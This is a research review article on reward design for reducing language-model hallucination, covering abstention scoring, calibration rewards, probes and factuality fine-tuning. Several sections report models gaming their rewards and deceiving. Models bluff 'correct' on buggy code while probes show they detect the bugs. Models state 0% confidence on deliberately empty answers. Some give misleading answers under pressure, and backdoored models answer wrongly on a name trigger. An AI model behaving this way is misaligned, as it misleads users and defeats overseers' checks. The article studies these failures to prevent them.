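Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to pretraining. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday follow none. They prove that a model's error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its error rate on the easier task of classifying statements as valid or invalid, provided that its probabilities roughly match the training text. It follows that, for arbitrary facts, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

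Post-training could fix this by teaching the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers care about discourage abstaining. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods, so a change that makes a model abstain more often can seem to have made it worse.

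In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this incentive by giving the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They then added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 49% to 42%. With a one-point penalty for errors, however, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, even though it made the model much more reliable.

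As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Such instructions can also show how often a model's abstentions avoid errors. On the ordinary questions, GPT-5-mini abstained 63.2% of the time and got 16.0% right. When told to make its best guess, it abstained only 1.5% of the time and got 21.8% right. Only about 9% of its additional attempts were therefore right, so it had mostly been abstaining where it would have been wrong.

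The arithmetic behind the incentive is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much hallucination the tests cause. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* adds that new scoring rules directly affect training only where a benchmark also serves as training data. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, so developers do sometimes accept the trade-off. People also rarely state a confidence threshold when they question a chatbot, which Kalai and colleagues list as a weakness of open rubrics.

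A more practical objection is that models may not follow the stated rule. The four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered. Moon found much weaker compliance in 12 versions of small open models. At a 75% threshold, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, the models practically ignored the threshold, and raising it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

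Moon then told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be correct, so they no longer had to judge that themselves. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. After further training on four different thresholds, one model answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test Moon had specified in advance. Stating the rule therefore seems useful for measuring whether a model can adjust its caution, but a small model won't necessarily follow it.

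### Training with a reward for "I don't know"

A developer can also build the threshold into the training reward instead of putting it in the prompt. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This sets the threshold at 50%, by the formula above. They compared this reward with an ordinary binary reward, which gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know".

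The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer. Under the binary reward both earn −1, so neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the pair. Under the three-valued reward the abstention earns 0, which is above the average of −0.5, so training reinforces it.

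The two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, were trained on questions from one dataset and tested on four, including that one. The table shows Llama's average results with access to retrieved documents. The abstention figures are what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers from the total.

| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
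| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The three-valued reward produced 28.9 percentage points fewer hallucinations than the binary one, a relative reduction of about 61%, but also 7.8 points fewer correct answers. On net, about four-fifths of the extra abstentions replaced errors and one-fifth replaced correct answers, which is worthwhile wherever a wrong answer does real harm.

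Wei and colleagues also tested their model on hard questions that almost no method could answer. It abstained on 84.5% of them and hallucinated on the rest, while the model trained with the binary reward hallucinated on nearly all of them. But on a set of school maths problems, their model abstained only 2.7% of the time. A model trained with an older method, which uses examples to teach it to say "I don't know", abstained on 91.3% of the same problems.

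The researchers tried other rewards for abstaining as well. These are the results on the dataset they trained on, with the threshold implied by each reward:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues prefer the neutral reward of 0 because it gives the best score on their main measure, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. But that measure also counts an abstention as zero, so it favours a reward of 0. If an abstention were worth half a point, the 0.5 reward would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The right reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which a developer has to judge separately for each use.

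Wei and colleagues also tried measuring what the model knew before training, by sampling 256 answers to each question. If none was correct, they gave +1 for "I don't know" during training. This reduced hallucinations from 47.7% to 38.3% under the binary reward, but made almost no difference under the three-valued reward (18.8% against 18.9%). They think the measurement went out of date as the model's knowledge changed during training.

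### Paying for a claim that nobody checked

TruthRL's grader had a reference answer for every question, but for many tasks, a checker can confirm only one kind of answer. For instance, a test can prove that a program has a bug, but passing every test doesn't prove that it has none. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied rewards for such tasks. In one task, a model reads a short Python program and answers either "buggy", with an input that makes the program fail, or "correct". A checker can run the input, but "correct" earns a reward without any check, so a model that bluffs by calling a buggy program correct always earns that reward.

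Three numbers determine which answer pays better on a buggy program:

- b is the reward for the unchecked verdict.
- r is the reward for the other verdict when the checker accepts the evidence.
- p is the share of the model's attempts at evidence that the checker accepts, measured before training.

The bluff earns b every time. An honest attempt earns r with probability p and otherwise nothing, so it earns pr on average. Honesty should therefore persist when pr/b is greater than 1. This is the abstention formula again, with c = r, a = b and w = 0.

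One model had p = 0.77. If both verdicts earn one point, pr/b is 0.77, so bluffing earns more on average. In a group of four bluffs and four honest attempts, the bluffs earn 1 each and the attempts average 0.77. The group's average is 0.885, so training reinforces the bluffs even though the honest attempts usually succeed. To reverse this, the developer has to reward the checked answer more than 1/0.77, or about 1.3, times as much as a bluff. With r = 1.5 and b = 1, pr/b is about 1.16, and training should favor honest attempts.

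Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on three kinds of task. One was logic puzzles, in which the model judges whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. A checker could confirm either verdict in these puzzles, but the researchers deliberately rewarded one verdict without requiring proof, to imitate the code task, where a checker can't confirm both.

| Task | Verdict that pays without a check | Attempt that the checker can confirm | What the model does if honesty collapses |
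|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | "It follows", without a proof | "It doesn't follow", with a list of everything that does | Claims that false conclusions follow |
| Python programs | "Correct" | "Buggy", with an input that fails | Approves buggy programs |
| School maths | "I don't know" | An answer to the problem | Claims ignorance of problems it could solve |

The maths task shows that a large penalty for errors can make a model less honest. The model answered 70.1% of problems correctly before training. By the formula, if the penalty is above about 2.3 points, abstaining on every problem gives a higher reward than answering every problem. The model would then say "I don't know" even to problems it can solve, which would look like an improvement to anyone counting only hallucinations.

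No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as at most 20% honest verdicts on the items where bluffing was possible. Most runs well below 1 did collapse. Just below 1, either outcome was possible, because the model gets better at finding evidence as it trains. In the four runs that started at a ratio of 0.95 with p = 0.77, the model at first bluffed more and more. Its success rate then rose to about 0.87, which raised the ratio above 1, and all four runs recovered to between 68% and 85% honest verdicts.

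To test whether the checking mattered, the researchers ran a control that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. They compared nine pairs of runs below the threshold. All nine random-reward runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs survived and two ended in between. The random reward did not depend on the quality of the evidence, so it did not train the model to improve it.

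The simple ratio leaves out the programs that really are correct. Learning to call those programs "correct" also makes the model more likely to say the same of buggy ones, so runs only slightly above the threshold became less honest before they improved. At a ratio of 1.25, both code models' honesty fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. It helped to train first with a large reward for checked answers and then reduce it. After this initial phase, one model stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92, but it fell to between 4% and 15% without the phase.

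### Paying too much for the checked answer

Too large a reward for the checked verdict teaches a model to report bugs that aren't there. Before training, the two code models called 80% and 74% of correct programs correct. After training at a ratio of 2, the figures were almost unchanged, at 79% and 78%. At a ratio of 3, they fell to 45% and 52%, so the models were calling about half of all correct programs buggy.

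Bottman and Oblomkov had predicted from measurements on the starting models that this damage would begin at a ratio of about 2.2. They recommend keeping the ratio below that level but above 1 by some margin. This range is fairly narrow for code, and where it falls depends on the model. Where a checker can confirm both verdicts, a simpler solution is to award points only for valid evidence. The logic models they trained this way stayed at least 90% honest throughout.

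All the models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and each code setting had only one run. The exact thresholds may not hold for larger models, but the comparison between a certain reward and an uncertain one should still matter.

### What the model still represents after it starts bluffing

A model that approves every program might have lost the ability to find bugs, or it might still detect them but no longer report them. Bottman and Oblomkov tested which was true on the easier of their logic puzzles. They fitted a probe before reinforcement learning to tell whether a conclusion followed, then applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed.

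The probe still ranked the puzzles well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, so it almost always gave a higher score to a conclusion that followed than to one that didn't. The models had therefore kept the information they needed for an honest verdict. This is good evidence that the training had taught them to misreport, because the probe would have separated the two kinds of conclusion less well if the models had lost that information.

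However, the probe's scores had shifted. With its original cutoff, the probe classified between 55% and 98% of the false conclusions as true, in line with what the models now said. A developer who used it as a lie detector without adjusting the cutoff would have taken most of the bluffs for sincere mistakes. The shift also leaves some doubt about whether the probe measured only what the model treats as true or also, in part, the verdict the model was about to give.

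Fact-checking long answers leaves a similar gap when the source doesn't cover a claim. If the grader accepts such claims, they earn the sure reward b, and training favors them over checkable claims whenever the checkable ones fail too often. If the grader marks them as false, the model loses points for true but obscure facts. Giving them no reward and no penalty is probably the best compromise, although nobody has tested the bluffing threshold on open-ended writing. Training on truth labels can make a model much more careful about claims that someone checks, but it can also teach the model to state false claims that earn a reward unchecked, while still representing the truth internally.

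## Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

A fixed reward for abstaining only teaches a model to judge whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. To learn how confident the model is, a developer can ask for a probability with every answer and score that too. Scoring the probability still requires a truth label for every answer.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines a score for the answer with a score for the stated probability. Several later methods build on this approach, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

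### Why the real chance is the best report

The model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

The first term gives one point for a right answer, and the second subtracts the Brier score. At 80% confidence, a right answer scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong one scores −0.64.

Now suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. The model earns 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² the rest of the time, so its expected reward is

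p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

In the last form, q appears only inside a square that is subtracted. The square is smallest, at zero, when q = p, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the real chance. That reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the expected rewards are:

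| Stated confidence q | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −0.40 |

A reward for correctness alone would pay 0.3 on average in every row, so it gives the model no reason to avoid saying 100%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a reward like this one amounts to grading the same answer under every abstention threshold at once. A model that states 60% confidence is treated as answering wherever the threshold is below 60% and abstaining wherever it is higher. The final score is a weighted average of the grades across all thresholds, and RLCR gives the low thresholds more weight.

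### How a model can game its confidence score

The method fails without the point for a correct answer. If the reward is only −(q − c)², a model that gives its best answer with p = 0.3 and honestly states 30% has an expected reward of −(0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09) = −0.21. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states 0% gets 0, the highest possible reward.

Damani and colleagues trained a model on the confidence score alone. Before training, it answered 63% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. Afterward, its accuracy was zero, but its calibration was perfect because it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. When they applied the same reward only to the text after the answer, accuracy was 62%.

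This kind of gaming is closer to concealment, because the model withholds its best guess. It isn't lying in the narrow sense, since the model correctly describes the answer it gives as worthless.

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe. Write f(q) for the reward for a right answer and g(q) for the reward for a wrong one. Three conditions are enough:

- As q rises, f never falls and g never rises.
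- The slopes satisfy q·f′(q) = −(1 − q)·g′(q), which makes the real chance the best report.
- At confidence close to zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The third condition ensures that a model can't gain by giving wrong answers on purpose. If a model reports its confidence honestly, a slightly better chance of being right makes the reward f(q) a little more likely and g(q) a little less likely, so its expected reward changes in proportion to f(q) − g(q). By the first condition, this difference is smallest at q = 0. If it isn't negative there, it isn't negative anywhere, and a better chance of being right never lowers the model's expected reward.

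RLCR passes because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at q = 0. It would fail if the Brier penalty were doubled, since a right answer at zero confidence would then earn 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one would earn 0. With honest reporting, the expected reward would be p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 50%, so the model would gain by giving up on those harder questions.

To see whether models find these loopholes, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with different rewards on four datasets. The table shows the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack the paragraphs needed to answer them.

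| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts. But the same reward barely lowered accuracy on one maths dataset and reduced it to zero on another, and Tan and colleagues do not establish why. RLCR stayed within about two points of correctness-only training on all four datasets.

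Selective gaming is easy to miss because overall accuracy can rise during training, and calibration figures will look excellent, even while the model gives up on more and more hard questions.

### Why a log score is riskier

The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gives a penalty of −ln q when the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. Unlike the Brier penalty, this penalty has no upper limit. A right answer stated at 1% confidence loses 4.6 points, and one stated at 0.1% loses 6.9.

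Damani and colleagues prove that the bonus for correctness must be at least as large as the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one, at every level of confidence q. With the Brier score, this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds one, so a one-point bonus is always enough. With the log score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough. Under the log score with a one-point bonus, giving up earns a higher expected score than trying whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

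They demonstrated this with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next. With the log score, it soon gave an invalid answer at 0% confidence almost every time. With the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. But on HotpotQA, the log version of their method didn't collapse, and scored 59.5% against RLCR's 62.1%.

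A simple repair is to scale down the log score. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19, which makes it safe for any chance above 1 in 203, and accuracy stayed normal. Clipping the stated confidence at a minimum of 1 in 203 removes the remaining incentive. With these limits, a developer can use the log score if they prefer it, perhaps because it punishes confident errors more severely.

### What RLCR does to accuracy and calibration

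In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong, and then stated its confidence.

Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bins, weighted by bin size, so an error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points. The unfamiliar questions came from six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

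| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Correctness-only training produced a model that stated between 90% and 100% confidence in nearly all its answers. On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, the error fell by more than half to 0.21, which is still too high to trust the model's stated confidence. In a second experiment, which trained on maths problems, RLCR cut the error on unfamiliar questions from 0.49 to 0.25 and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

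Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty. Adding that prompt to the correctness-only model reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error only to 0.09.

Calibration error can make a model look better than it is, though. On CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time, the correctness-only model looked well calibrated because it always claimed to be 85% to 100% sure. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence and agreement between samples had similar calibration errors, about 0.04 each, but agreement was more than twice as good at separating questions by how likely the model was to be right. The ranking was reversed in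 the small trivia test, so developers probably need to compare the two on their own data.

The RLCR reward favours a model that distinguishes between questions it is more and less likely to answer correctly. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being correct on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. If it assigns 60% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated and receives an average reward of 0.36. If it assigns 90% and 30% to the corresponding halves, it receives an average of 0.45.

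### Successors to RLCR

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) ask the model for a second number, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. When the answer is right, the reward includes a penalty for any gap between the two numbers. When the answer is wrong, the penalty instead grows with the model's confidence in its reasoning. They train their models on maths problems from the Big-Math dataset and test them on six maths benchmarks and six sets of unfamiliar questions.

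| Model and training | Maths accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
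| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

RL-ARC improves on RLCR throughout, but by much less than RLCR improves on correctness-only training. Most of the gain in calibration comes from the penalty on wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B trained with only that penalty had an error of 0.15 on unfamiliar questions, slightly lower than with the full method.

Combining the two penalties also changes which stated confidence gets the highest reward. With both weights set to 1, a model that is right half the time would maximize its reward by stating 40%, because lower confidence in the answer reduces the penalty for stating low confidence in the reasoning. The combined reward is therefore no longer a proper scoring rule. Lowering stated confidence helps when models are overconfident, as they usually are on unfamiliar questions, but it could make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

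These results also complicate the claim that calibration does not reduce accuracy. In Lee and Lee's tests, RLCR scored 0.6 to 2 points below correctness-only training on maths with the Qwen models, and 7.4 points below it with a Llama model. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that combined rewards noticeably reduce accuracy, and proposes training the reasoning and the confidence statement separately. The proof for RLCR shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but a real training run may not reach that behaviour.

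Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, describe the model's uncertainty in words. They sample the model's answers, measure its confidence and how much the answers vary in meaning, and turn the results into a description of whether the model has the knowledge and whether it answers accordingly. They add these descriptions to the training data and base the reward on both correctness and uncertainty. They report better factual accuracy and truthfulness on four benchmarks, but their system also looks up relevant passages, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone.

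### What training for approval does to calibration

RLHF caused the first widely noticed damage to calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), citing OpenAI's report on GPT-4, says that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration even as accuracy improves. This early evidence concerned the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the confidence RLHF models stated in words was better calibrated than those probabilities, so RLHF did not harm every measure of confidence equally.

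RLHF changes many things at once. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to isolate the effect of approval-seeking by giving Qwen3-8B one point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, subtracting one for contradicting it, and adding up to half a point for confident language. Sahoo then tested the model on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions.

Despite the paper's title, calibration barely changed. The error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 38% of the time if training had no effect (p = 0.38). This is weak evidence in either direction. The training was short, and Qwen3-8B had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled cases before training, so stronger training might have worsened calibration more. The test also measured the probabilities of the answer options, which are a poor guide to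 the confidence a model would express to a user it was trying to please.

The evidence against correctness-only rewards is much stronger, since they left models badly overconfident in experiments by Damani and colleagues and by Lee and Lee. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) offers a proof that the updates from such rewards do not point towards better calibration. Replacing human raters with a fact-checker will therefore not by itself make a model's stated confidence accurate.

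### What the stated number is aimed at

A confidence reward scores a model's stated confidence against the truth label, not against what the model believes. Damani and colleagues point out that a finished answer is either right or wrong. The chance p that it is right can therefore only mean the share of correct answers among all those that look equally good to the model. Training moves the stated confidence towards that share, whatever the model's confidence was beforehand.

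Wrong labels therefore distort the stated confidence as well as the answer.

Training a model to state its confidence accurately may leave its internal representations mostly unchanged. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training on stated confidence greatly improved calibration but barely changed the model's internal activity. Almost all of the change in its output was in the digit that states the confidence. This suggests the model already had a signal related to its chance of being right and learned to state it as a more accurate number.

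Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared models' stated confidence with estimates from probes on their internal activity. They mainly studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to forecast news events. Its forecasts were right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 93%, and 44% of the time when it was 75%. The overall calibration error was 0.093 for its stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe.

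The probe's advantage does not show that the model knew the right odds and misreported them. The probe ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than stated confidence did (an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758), and the researchers had fitted it to records of which forecasts came true. Much of its advantage could come from learning to convert the model's internal signals into frequencies, which a confidence reward also teaches.

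A second test used a maths model already trained for calibration. After a further statistical correction, the model's stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe still ranked answers better than any other signal, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the next best. Calibration training can therefore make stated confidence accurate on average without making it reflect everything the model represents about individual answers.

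*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tries to close this gap by training a model to state the probe's score. This brings the training target closer to the model's internal state, but the probe has to be calibrated, which again requires truth labels.

RLCR is therefore best understood as a truth-label method. When it trains a model with 70% internal confidence to report 40%, it could be teaching dishonesty if the 70% is a real belief that persists after training. It seems more sensible to treat the 70% as an uncorrected estimate, much as a forecaster with a poor record should lower their confidence in a strong hunch before sharing it. The 40% figure serves users better whether or not the 70% is a real belief.

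### Why a calibrated model can still conceal

The reward depends on whether an answer is right and whether its stated confidence is accurate, but not on what the answer leaves out. A model asked whether a product is safe could correctly say, with well-calibrated 95% confidence, that the product passed its last inspection, without mentioning that it had failed three earlier inspections.

The user may also never see the model's probabilities. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a student who asks what caused the collapse of Bronze Age civilisations. A model might assign a 40% probability to invasions by the "Sea Peoples" and 30% to climate change, then write a confident paragraph about the invasions. The student would be misled even if the model's probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

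An experiment by Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, shows how far the two can differ. They asked open models to rate how likely each answer was to be true and how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. Some test scenarios, including ones from MASK, pressured the model without telling it to say anything false. A second model flagged the deceptive answers.

For two of the models, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, flagged answers scored 0.22 to 0.49 lower than other answers on likely truth, but only 0.02 to 0.18 lower on how firmly the model could defend them. When the researchers showed the models their flagged answers in a fresh conversation, the models still gave them low truth ratings. So a model can write a misleading answer and, if asked, rate it as probably false, but readers who see only the answer don't get that warning. Readers shown two deceptive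 answers to the same prompt said 78% of the time that they would be more likely to follow the one with the higher defence rating.

Training can widen the gap between how readily a model defends an answer and how true it rates that answer. Asad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices, none of which included confidence ratings. On two tests not used in training, the model's readiness to defend deceptive answers rose by about 0.10, while its rating of their truth hardly changed.

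This makes a low truth rating a useful sign of deception. For Qwen, it separated deceptive answers from others with an AUROC of 0.88 on one test and 0.86 on MASK. It stops being useful when training has changed the rating along with the answer. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name, appeared in the prompt. Two of these models gave their false answers average truth ratings of 0.84 and 0.87, and for one of them, confidence distinguished false answers from correct ones no better than chance. Self-reports can't show whether such a model has come to believe the false answer or has learned to rate all its answers highly.

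## Rewarding claims the model itself is confident in

A developer who can't afford a truth label for every answer can instead reward claims the model is confident in. This should discourage guessing, but it can't correct an error the model is confident in. Researchers have trained the same models with truth labels and with confidence labels, and their results give some idea of how much worse confidence labels work.

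### Two ways to label the same biographies

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, trained Llama-1 and Llama-2, two open models with 7 billion parameters, to write biographies and answer medical questions. To get preference pairs without paying human raters, they had Llama-1 write ten short biographies of each of 296 people and GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims. Each biography received a score, and the higher-scoring of any two biographies of the same person became the preferred answer. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the whole set had about 13,300 pairs, minus ties.

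The researchers scored the biographies in two ways:

- For the fact-check labels, they used an automated version of FActScore, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.
- For the confidence labels, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and Llama-1 answered it 20 times. A program grouped the matching answers, and the largest group's share became the claim's score. A biography's score was the average over its claims.

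The question has to be unambiguous. If GPT-3.5 wrote "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" instead of "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", the answers might split between the cello and basketball, and the model would seem unsure that he plays the cello.

Suppose a text says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the model answers the matching question with "Sydney" 14 times, "Canberra" five times and "Melbourne" once. The claim's score is 14/20, or 0.70. A text that named Sydney would also get 0.70, because the score depends only on the size of the largest group. The method therefore rewards a model for writing about subjects where it has a settled answer. The score is still a rough measure of belief, because a text by the same model will usually contain that answer.

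The table shows the average number of correct and wrong facts per answer, for people and medical conditions that the researchers kept out of training.

| Model and labels | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, before preference training | 13.78 | 12.16 | 10.75 | 6.31 |
| Llama-1, fact-check labels | 14.81 | 3.75 | 10.88 | 4.50 |
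| Llama-1, confidence labels | 10.59 | 2.94 | 12.31 | 6.88 |
| Llama-2, before preference training | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| Llama-2, fact-check labels | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| Llama-2, confidence labels | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |
| Llama-2-Chat, trained with RLHF | 19.03 | 6.41 | 9.63 | 5.50 |

Training Llama-2 on either fact-check or confidence labels removed about 60% of the errors in its biographies. Fact-check labels also raised the number of correct facts by 40%, while confidence labels lowered it by 7%. This may be because a true claim the model is unsure of gets full credit from a fact-check but a lower score under confidence labels. The RLHF model wrote more correct facts than the confidence-trained model, but about three times as many wrong ones.

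Confidence labels did worse on medicine. They removed 29% of Llama-2's errors, compared with 49% for fact-check labels, and they raised Llama-1's errors from 6.31 to 6.88 per answer. Llama-1's answers also contained more correct facts, so the share of facts that were correct still rose slightly, from 63.0% to 64.2%. When Tian and colleagues further trained Llama-2-Chat on confidence labels, its biographies had more correct facts and fewer errors, but its medical errors rose from 5.50 to 5.69 per answer.

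All the confidence samples came from Llama-1, so only the Llama-1 rows test a model trained on its own beliefs. The Llama-2 rows test a model trained on an older model's beliefs, which apparently works quite well.

The comparison also favours the fact-check labels somewhat, because the researchers counted errors with the same automated procedure that produced those labels. Human checkers confirmed that fact-check training improved Llama-1's biographies, from 58% to 85% correct, but they did not check the models trained on confidence.

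Reported gains in factuality deserve some suspicion. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five later training methods and could not fully reproduce any of them. On a shared set of tests, almost no result was significantly better than the untrained model's. One of the five methods, FAITH, builds its reward partly from the consistency of the model's own answers. In the reproduction, its reinforcement learning stage improved scores by an average of 0.33 points, compared with the published 1.20, and the trained model's answers to questions that called for long text shrank to a single word. The reproduction left out one of FAITH's five stages, so it isn't a perfect test.

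### Training on text the model believes

A developer can also skip the scoring of pairs and have the model imitate chosen texts. Verified text seems the obvious choice, but the experiments in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) suggest otherwise. The researchers took three open models with about 7 billion parameters and prepared several training sets for each:

1. They started either from Wikipedia text or from text that the model had written on the same subject.
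2. They split each text into claims and filtered them. One filter kept the claims that a checking program could confirm in the Wikipedia article. The other kept the claims that a probe on the model's internal activity classified as true.
3. Another model merged the remaining claims into a new text. If no claims were left, the new text was a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" the person.
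4. They kept the same number of claims in each version, so that a model couldn't gain merely by learning to write less.

The table gives the share of claims that Wikipedia supported when the trained models wrote biographies of new people. The control in the fourth row kept claims at random.

| Training text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
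| Wikipedia, claims the probe accepts | 66.9% | 42.6% | – |
| Model's own text, random claims | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Model's own text, claims Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Model's own text, claims the probe accepts | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

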